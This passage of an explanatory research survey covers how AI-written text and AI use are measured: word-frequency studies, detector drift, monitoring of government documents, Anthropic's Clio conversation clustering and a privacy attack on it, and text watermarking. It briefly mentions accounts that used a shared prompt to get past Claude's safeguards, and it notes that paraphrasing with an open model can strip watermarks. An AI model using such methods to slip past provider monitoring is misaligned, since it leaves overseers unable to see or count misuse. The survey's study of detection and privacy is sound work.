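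That average gives many rare words nearly as much weight as common ones. Adding up the published rates instead shows that combined use of the 20 words rose 4%, from 214 to 223 per million. Most of that rise comes from "align", which podcasters may have used more because they were discussing AI alignment. Lex Fridman's show also grew from about 21% to 31% of all the words in the data, so a change in his guests could affect the totals.

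Anderson and colleagues found that "delve" rose by 47%, close to the 44% above. Their result was not statistically significant because it rests on roughly 31 uses before and 50 after. "Crucial" rose in the large study but fell by 25% in their smaller one. Anderson and colleagues leave the cause open, noting that many of these words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT and that their study has no counterfactual.

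An experiment in the larger study shows that people can pick up words from a chatbot. In a guessing game, 496 participants talked with a chatbot that consistently used one of two randomly assigned words, such as "mug" or "cup". After a three-minute break, they described new pictures for an imagined human partner, using the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. This is strong evidence of a short-term effect. It doesn't show that a word like "delve" stays with someone for months, because the test came minutes later, in a game that rewards people for using words their partner understands.

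### From words to opinions

Yakura and colleagues ask whether more consequential habits of thought could spread the same way, and Anderson and colleagues raise a similar concern about political and social beliefs. Their data cannot answer this, because a speaker can switch from "explore" to "delve" without changing any belief, and two people can use the same word for different ideas. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites research that found 5 to 13 distinct meanings for common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people.

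A model could also persuade many people to support a policy without changing their vocabulary, so unchanged vocabulary doesn't show that a model had no influence on opinion. Measuring persuasion requires asking people what they believe before and after they use the model, and preferably comparing them with a randomly chosen group that doesn't use it.

Research on content comes closer to measuring influence than word counts do. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question they were supposed to answer. Models also changed the meaning of older human essays when told to correct only the grammar. If many people publish neutral essays, readers will see fewer firm opinions, but the essays don't show whether the writers' own opinions changed.

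### When human writing comes to resemble AI writing

As with the astronomy papers, the measured share is too high if people absorb AI words and too low if they avoid them. The podcast figures give a rough idea of how large these errors could be. Take the earlier example of an adjective that occurs in 1% of human sentences and 11% of AI sentences, and suppose that people's own use of it changes while the analyst still assumes 1%:

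| Change in people's own use of the word | Estimate when the true share is 0% | Estimate when the true share is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10.0% |
| +11% | 1.1% | 11.0% |
| +44% | 4.4% | 14.0% |
| −35% | −3.5% | 6.9% |

The changes in the last three rows are the sizes found in podcasts.

Absorption cannot explain much of the rise in the most conspicuous markers. If scientists' own use of "delves" had grown by 44%, as it did in speech, that would account for less than 2% of the word's 28-fold excess in biomedical abstracts. Absorption matters more for weaker markers. Those in astronomy papers were about 2.6 times as frequent as expected in 2025, so an 11% rise in astronomers' own use would account for about 7% of the excess.

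Ordinary changes in language can cause larger errors. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) imagined that language models had spread in 2010, so that only older texts were reliable human examples. They fitted the mixture method to abstracts from 2010 and applied it to later human ones. The method estimated that AI wrote 2.3% of sentences in 2010 and 15.1% in 2020, although the true share was practically zero. The estimate drifted upward by an average of 1.3 percentage points a year. The drift can be far smaller in other collections, as it was for the NeurIPS reviews of 2019 to 2022.

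The same team estimated the rise in AI use by 2025 in two ways. Detectors trained on 2020 texts gave a figure more than three times as high as their own method, which is also trained on recent, unlabelled texts. They think the lower figure is closer to the truth, and Pangram's result supports this. But their method misses more AI text than conventional detectors do, so the lower figure may be too low.

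Drift does not push every detector the same way. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, compared manuscripts by non-native English speakers before and after professional editing by people. In texts from before ChatGPT, editing raised one detector's false positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered another's from 16.7% to 7.6%. (One of the three works for the company that did the editing.)

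Unscripted speech could provide a very rough correction, since it shows how people's own use of a word has changed. It is only rough because speech and formal prose draw on different vocabularies. For example, "underscore" became rarer in podcasts in the same months that it spread in research papers. The podcast studies also cover only English. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) finds that words favoured by AI have become more common in news writing in other languages too, but news sites may publish AI text, so this doesn't distinguish words that people have adopted from words in text that AI wrote.

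### Ten government sources

Governments' disclosures of their AI use are incomplete. US agencies, for example, must publish lists of their AI uses, but the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, propose looking for traces of AI in the documents that governments publish. Outsiders can do this without permission.

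The pilot study ran Pangram on 3,068 documents from six Chinese and four American sources, from 2021 and from 2024 to April 2026. Pangram splits each document into passages and reports the fraction it classifies as AI-generated. The figures below are averages of that fraction, so 10% could mean that AI wrote one document in ten or a tenth of every document.

| Source | Documents from 2026 | Average flagged fraction, 2026 | 95% interval |
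|---|---|---|---|
| *PLA Daily*, the Chinese army's newspaper (commentary) | 100 | 14% | 9% to 21% |
| Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator | 100 | 13% | 7% to 19% |
| Chinese science ministry | 42 | 11% | 2% to 21% |
| Chinese State Council documents | 19 | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Official commentary on Chinese policies | 100 | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Other Chinese ministries' documents | 65 | 0% | 0% to 1% |
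| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 35 | 10% | 4% to 17% |
| News from DARPA, the US military research agency | 13 | 8% | 0% to 20% |
| *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal | 86 | 1% | 0% to 3% |
| White House science office | 5 | 0% | 0% to 0% |

In 2021 the estimate was 0% for every source except the Chinese internet regulator, at 1%. By 2026 the average was 7% for the Chinese sources (interval 2% to 12%) and 5% for the American ones (1% to 11%). The interval excludes zero for four sources (*PLA Daily*, the internet regulator, the Chinese science ministry and *Military Review*), which is reasonable evidence that some of their contributors use AI.

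There is little evidence for finer-grained estimates. The White House interval is exactly zero only because the bootstrap resamples the same five documents, none of which was flagged. Finding no AI text in five documents is compatible with up to 45% of such documents containing it. DARPA's 13 documents account for about two fifths of the American average.

Atkinson and O'Bryan note that the American signal appears in publications some distance from policymaking, while the Chinese signal appears closer to it. The type of document may explain this better. The regulator's figure pools eleven sections of its website, including news and commentary, and the example of a high-scoring page is a commentary on a new policy. The formal documents of both governments show almost nothing. (Official Chinese policy commentary doesn't fit this explanation, since it scores only 1%.)

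Pangram's maker and the training organisation BlueDot Impact helped to fund the study. Independent tests support the detector's accuracy in English, but Atkinson and O'Bryan acknowledge that there is little independent evidence for Chinese, the language of more than half of their documents. The near-zero scores for 2021 suggest few false positives in Chinese, but they don't show how much AI text the detector misses.

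### A fixed panel

For regular monitoring, Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest scoring the same sources every month, with selection rules registered in advance and a stable baseline. The sources should stay fixed because each one counts equally in its country's average. Replacing the Chinese ministries' documents with a second newspaper like *PLA Daily*, for example, would raise the Chinese average from about 7% to 9% even if no office had changed its use of AI. Researchers would also need to use one version of the detector throughout, or rescore the old documents after each update.

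Monthly figures for single sources would be very noisy. If Pangram flags documents either completely or not at all, detecting a rise from 10% to 20% with reasonable confidence takes about 200 documents in each month, but DARPA published only 13 in nearly four months. Testing ten sources every month at the usual 5% level would also produce about six false alarms a year. Quarterly or yearly averages would be more useful. Atkinson and O'Bryan would use a change only to decide where to investigate further, through interviews, procurement records or official AI policies.

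Even a precise panel would measure only AI use that leaves traces in public prose. It would miss an army's heavy use of AI for planning if the officers wrote their own essays, and it could show high AI use in an army that bans AI from planning but whose press office drafts everything with a chatbot.

### Accusations and races between states

Atkinson and O'Bryan warn that such monitoring could encourage governments to hide their AI use, lead to misleading accusations, and intensify a race if one state takes the figures as proof that a rival is adopting AI faster. For example, a headline could easily report their own averages of 7% and 5% as "China's government uses 40% more AI", even though the intervals overlap almost entirely, the two sets of sources are not equivalent, and the Chinese average would also be about 5% without *PLA Daily*.

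The paper exposes individuals too. It advises reporting aggregate trends rather than confident claims about single documents, but its appendix reprints randomly chosen high-scoring documents, including two *Military Review* essays with their authors' names. The journal's essays are by serving officers and researchers, who may have used AI only to edit their work or not at all. Readers could have judged the method just as well from excerpts without the names.

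## Conversations and watermarks: what AI providers can count

A company that runs a language model has evidence that outside researchers lack. It has the conversations in which people ask for text, so it can see requests for spam before any spam appears, even if the model refuses them. It can also adjust the model's word choices to put a hidden statistical mark in the output, which anyone with the right key can look for later. A count based on these marks doesn't require guessing how human writing has changed since 2022.

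### From conversations to clusters

Conversation logs are full of private matters, and no staff could read millions of them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic, the company behind Claude, has language models do the reading:

1. A small model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out private details.
2. Another program turns each description into an embedding and groups descriptions whose embeddings are close together.
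3. Clio drops every cluster that has too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the descriptions in each remaining cluster and writes a title and summary.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any that contain private information. Only then does an analyst see them.

Processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49.

To test Clio, the team generated 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic. Its accuracy was 84% on a second set about harmful subjects, partly because Claude tended to avoid such material.

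An accuracy of 94% is good enough for measuring common topics but not rare ones. If the 6% of errors were spread evenly over the other 19 topics, a topic that made up 0.1% of conversations would appear to make up about 0.4%.

Anthropic now warns researchers against using clusters to measure how common harms are. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that Clio's instructions favour clear descriptions of harmful behaviour, so a cluster's title can sound worse than its typical conversation. If researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one every time. Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters. Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories to measure shares, and using clusters to see what each category contains. With fixed categories, researchers can also measure error rates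 and correct for them.

### How a cluster becomes a case

In one cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together to produce spam, and removed them. Staff also used Clio to find a group of accounts that used the same complex prompt to obtain sexually explicit role-play, and others reselling access to Claude.

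In safety runs, Anthropic switches off some of the protections it uses in research. These runs keep small clusters, skip the final privacy check and can link results to individual accounts, although only a few authorised staff may see them. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts for appearing in a cluster, since some may belong to innocent users. In a manual check, an average of 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Still, the same system can both estimate a share of conversations and produce a list of suspects. Research runs can also prompt enforcement, because Anthropic passes aggregated findings about prohibited uses to its safeguards team.

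Clusters also help a company find errors in its other detectors. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the ratings with the flags from Anthropic's automatic classifiers. The two broadly agreed across clusters, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers often wrongly flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons and often missed translations of explicit text, so the share of conversations they flagged would be a poor measure of misuse.

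Clio can't find misuse that happens only once, because it detects patterns across many conversations. It also doesn't show what people did with the text afterwards.

### Company logs and public collections

Researchers without access to company logs can study public collections of conversations, but these don't represent ordinary use well. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on two such collections. WildChat, collected by offering people free access to OpenAI's models, contained many requests for image-generation prompts. LMSYS-Chat-1M, from a website for comparing models, contained many attempts to test the models' limits. By contrast, the largest category in a million Claude conversations from October 2024 was web and mobile app development, at just over 10%. The share of misuse in LMSYS-Chat-1M would therefore be a poor estimate of the share among Claude's customers.

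Anthropic has since used Clio to study education and the economy, and renamed it Anthropic Insights. In 2026 the company let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR design their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations from April and May. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the Stanford group found that over half the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

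The groups never saw the conversations, so they could not check Claude's judgments directly. They first tested their questions on WildChat, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic withheld all results from one Oxford question because it suspected that the wording had caused the model to answer wrongly.

The groups' agreement with Anthropic allowed them to publish findings that were inconvenient for the company. But Anthropic supplied the sample, excluded business customers and decided which clusters to release. In each study, it removed or redacted less than 5% of the clusters, including descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards.

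### Can the summaries give someone away?

Tamkin and colleagues also tested Clio's privacy protections on 5,000 conversations. A language model rated about 10% of the conversations as containing information that could identify a person or a small group, compared with 1.5% of the short descriptions and none of the final summaries.

That test measured accidental leaks. In *Cliopatra*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) considered an attacker who tries to extract a secret. They ran their own copy of Clio on invented medical conversations mixed with real public ones, and assumed the attacker already knew a person's age, gender and one symptom. The attacker could recover the person's illness with near certainty in up to 65% of cases, depending on which language models Clio used. With Claude models, the attacker named the right illness in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for an educated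 guess without the summaries.

The risk was much smaller in larger analyses. With 100,000 conversations and Claude models, the attacker could confidently recover about 2% of the illnesses, even when given five symptoms. But Clio's automatic privacy check flagged none of the 163 summaries that had revealed an illness in the smaller tests.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort, partly because an outsider would not know when a study was taking its sample. It also had privacy specialists at Imperial College London examine the clusters from the 2026 studies for two weeks, and they could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit doesn't rule out their attack, and that expanding researcher access will give more people the knowledge and motive to try it. The risk to a typical user seems small, but it depends on how hard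 attackers try, and checking ordinary summaries cannot measure that.

Differential privacy offers a formal guarantee: adding or removing any one person's data hardly changes the probability of any published result. In its simplest form,

*P*(result with the data) ≤ e^ε × *P*(result without the data),

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. A smaller ε means stronger protection. A common way to protect a count is to add random noise. If each person contributes one conversation and ε is 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14 conversations. That hardly matters for a group of 20,000, but a group of 20 could easily appear as 6 or 34. Rare kinds of misuse are therefore the hardest to measure privately.

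Written summaries are harder to protect than counts, so Tamkin and colleagues gave no formal privacy guarantee. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), from Google, applies differential privacy to both the clustering and the choice of keywords from which a model writes each summary. Google has since used the system to study people's requests for AI images (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, 2026).

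When Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of Urania with ε set to 25, only 15% to 51% of the attacker's confident answers were right, compared with 100% for Clio. At that setting the formula permits a factor of about 70 billion, so the formal guarantee is nearly empty and the practical benefit comes from the noise. They also note that Urania covers fewer topics even at weak settings. (Kairouz helped to develop Urania.)

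### A mark in the choice of words

Providers can also use watermarks to count their own text after it has left their systems. An EU code of practice calls for its signatories to put an invisible watermark on texts longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Anthropic signed the code and promises in *How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content* to include watermarking in all Claude models launched in the EU from 2 August 2026. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) reports that the watermarking applies worldwide and uses a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method.

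A language model normally computes a probability for every possible next word and draws a word at random according to those probabilities. A watermark replaces this draw with one that only looks random. In a well-studied scheme called Gumbel-max, a secret key and the last few words determine a number *U* between 0 and 1 for every candidate word. The model picks the word with the highest value of *U*^(1/*P*), where *P* is the word's probability. To anyone without the key, the choice looks like an ordinary random draw.

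Anyone with the key can recompute the number for each word in a text. In human writing, the numbers are spread evenly from 0 to 1 because the writer's choices have nothing to do with the key. Watermarked words tend to have high numbers. For example, when the model chooses between two equally likely words, it takes the one with the higher number. Only 1% of words chosen this way have a number below 0.1, compared with 10% of human words.

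Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts*, use this difference to estimate how much of a mixed text carries the watermark. Let *p* be that share and *F*(*x*) the fraction of the text's words with numbers up to *x*. The same fraction is *F*₀(*x*) for human words and *F*₁(*x*) for watermarked ones. Because the text is a mixture of the two, the Rogan–Gladen correction applies, with a low number as the test:

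*p* = (*F*₀(*x*) − *F*(*x*)) / (*F*₀(*x*) − *F*₁(*x*)).

If 5.5% of the words have numbers below 0.1, the share of watermarked text in the two-word example is (10 − 5.5) / (10 − 1), or 50%. The design of the watermark determines *F*₀, so nobody has to estimate it from old texts, but *F*₁ still has to come from watermarked text by a comparable model.

This estimate would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points for a single 500-word text, and about 0.5 points for 500 such texts together.

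Li and colleagues improve on this by using all the numbers and giving more weight to the most informative ones. They prove that, if *F*₁ is known accurately enough, their method's typical error is within a constant factor of the smallest possible for any method based on these numbers. When one open model continued 500 news-like documents, their estimates were off by 0.4 points on average, compared with 25 points for a method that labelled each word and counted the labels. Their error rose to 3.9 points when the model's choices were less random.

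Not every watermark allows such an estimate. In a popular alternative, the key labels some of the possible words green at each step, say half of them, and the model favours those. If 60% of the words in a text are green, perhaps 20% are watermarked and all of those are green, or perhaps 50% are watermarked and 70% of those are green. Li and colleagues prove that more text cannot settle the question unless one knows how strongly the model favoured green. Gumbel-max avoids the problem because watermarked words almost never have numbers close to zero, so the frequency of such numbers reveals the share of words without a watermark. (Claude uses a different scheme, so these error figures do not apply to it directly.)

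### Editing hides part of the share

Each number depends on several words, so editing destroys a larger share of the watermark than of the text. If the key uses the four preceding words, a number stays intact only if all five words are unchanged. Changing a random 10% of the words would leave about 59% of the numbers intact, so the estimated share would be about 59% even though the model wrote 90% of the words.

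Ye (2026), in *Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text*, estimates the share of documents that came from a watermarked model, including documents that people later edited. Without a limit on editing, the share could always be as high as 100%, because a thoroughly rewritten text looks human. Ye therefore assumes that some minimum part of the watermark survives and calculates a range for the share. When the true share was 20%, the range was about 14% to 38%. The lower end is valid as long as the false positive rate is correct, but the upper end depends on the assumption about editing, which cannot be confirmed from the documents. In simulations, an error of one percentage point in the false positive rate was harmless with 2,000 documents but made the ranges unreliable with 100,000.

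### A watermark that works only for groups

If a watermark can show that a student used AI to write an essay, the student has a reason to remove it. In *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, Han and Hashimoto (2026) propose a watermark too weak to show this for any single text. They borrow from randomised response, a survey technique for sensitive questions in which some answers are changed at random. A single "yes" therefore doesn't prove anything, but researchers can use the known probabilities to estimate the share of people whose true answer is "yes".

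The scheme uses a secret key to colour every possible text green or red, with equal probability. When the model produces a red text, it sometimes discards that text and writes another. At ε = 1, about 73% of watermarked texts are green, compared with 50% of all others. If 54.6% of a collection is green, the share of watermarked texts is (54.6 − 50) / (73.1 − 50), or about 20%. Finding that one text in this collection is green raises the probability that it is watermarked only from 20% to 27%.

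The scheme gives up some precision. In tests with 2,000 texts, the middle 90% of estimates extended about seven percentage points either way, which is tolerable for a share of 30% but useless for one of 2%. The scheme is also sensitive to editing, because changing a word in the part of a text that determines its colour effectively picks a new colour at random. It also protects single texts better than it protects authors. About 73 of an account's 100 watermarked posts would be green, compared with about 50, give or take five, for a human account, so anyone with the key could easily tell the two accounts apart.

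### Text and requests that no company counts

A provider's watermark can identify only text from that provider's models. If AI wrote 30% of the posts on a platform, and watermarked models wrote a third of those, a perfect count of watermarked posts would give 10%. The figure would fall if users switched to models without watermarks, even if they used AI as much as before. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can leave the watermark out, and using such a model to paraphrase a watermarked text can remove most of the signal. Companies also have no logs of misuse on these computers, so a fall in misuse at one provider may only mean that the people responsible have gone elsewhere.

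Watermarks are also harder to detect in short texts. *Watermarking* (2026) finds in a simulation that a text of around 200 tokens may be too short for a firm verdict after ordinary editing, and many social media posts are much shorter. Pooling posts helps only if they carry a watermark.

Outsiders also need the company's help to count. The EU code lets providers restrict access to their detectors while the results are unreliable, as long as verified experts can still get useful access. Without such access, the public has to accept the company's figure. An auditor could test that figure by adding texts of known origin to a collection, some written by people and some watermarked and then edited. The auditor would then ask the company to estimate the share without telling it which texts were added.
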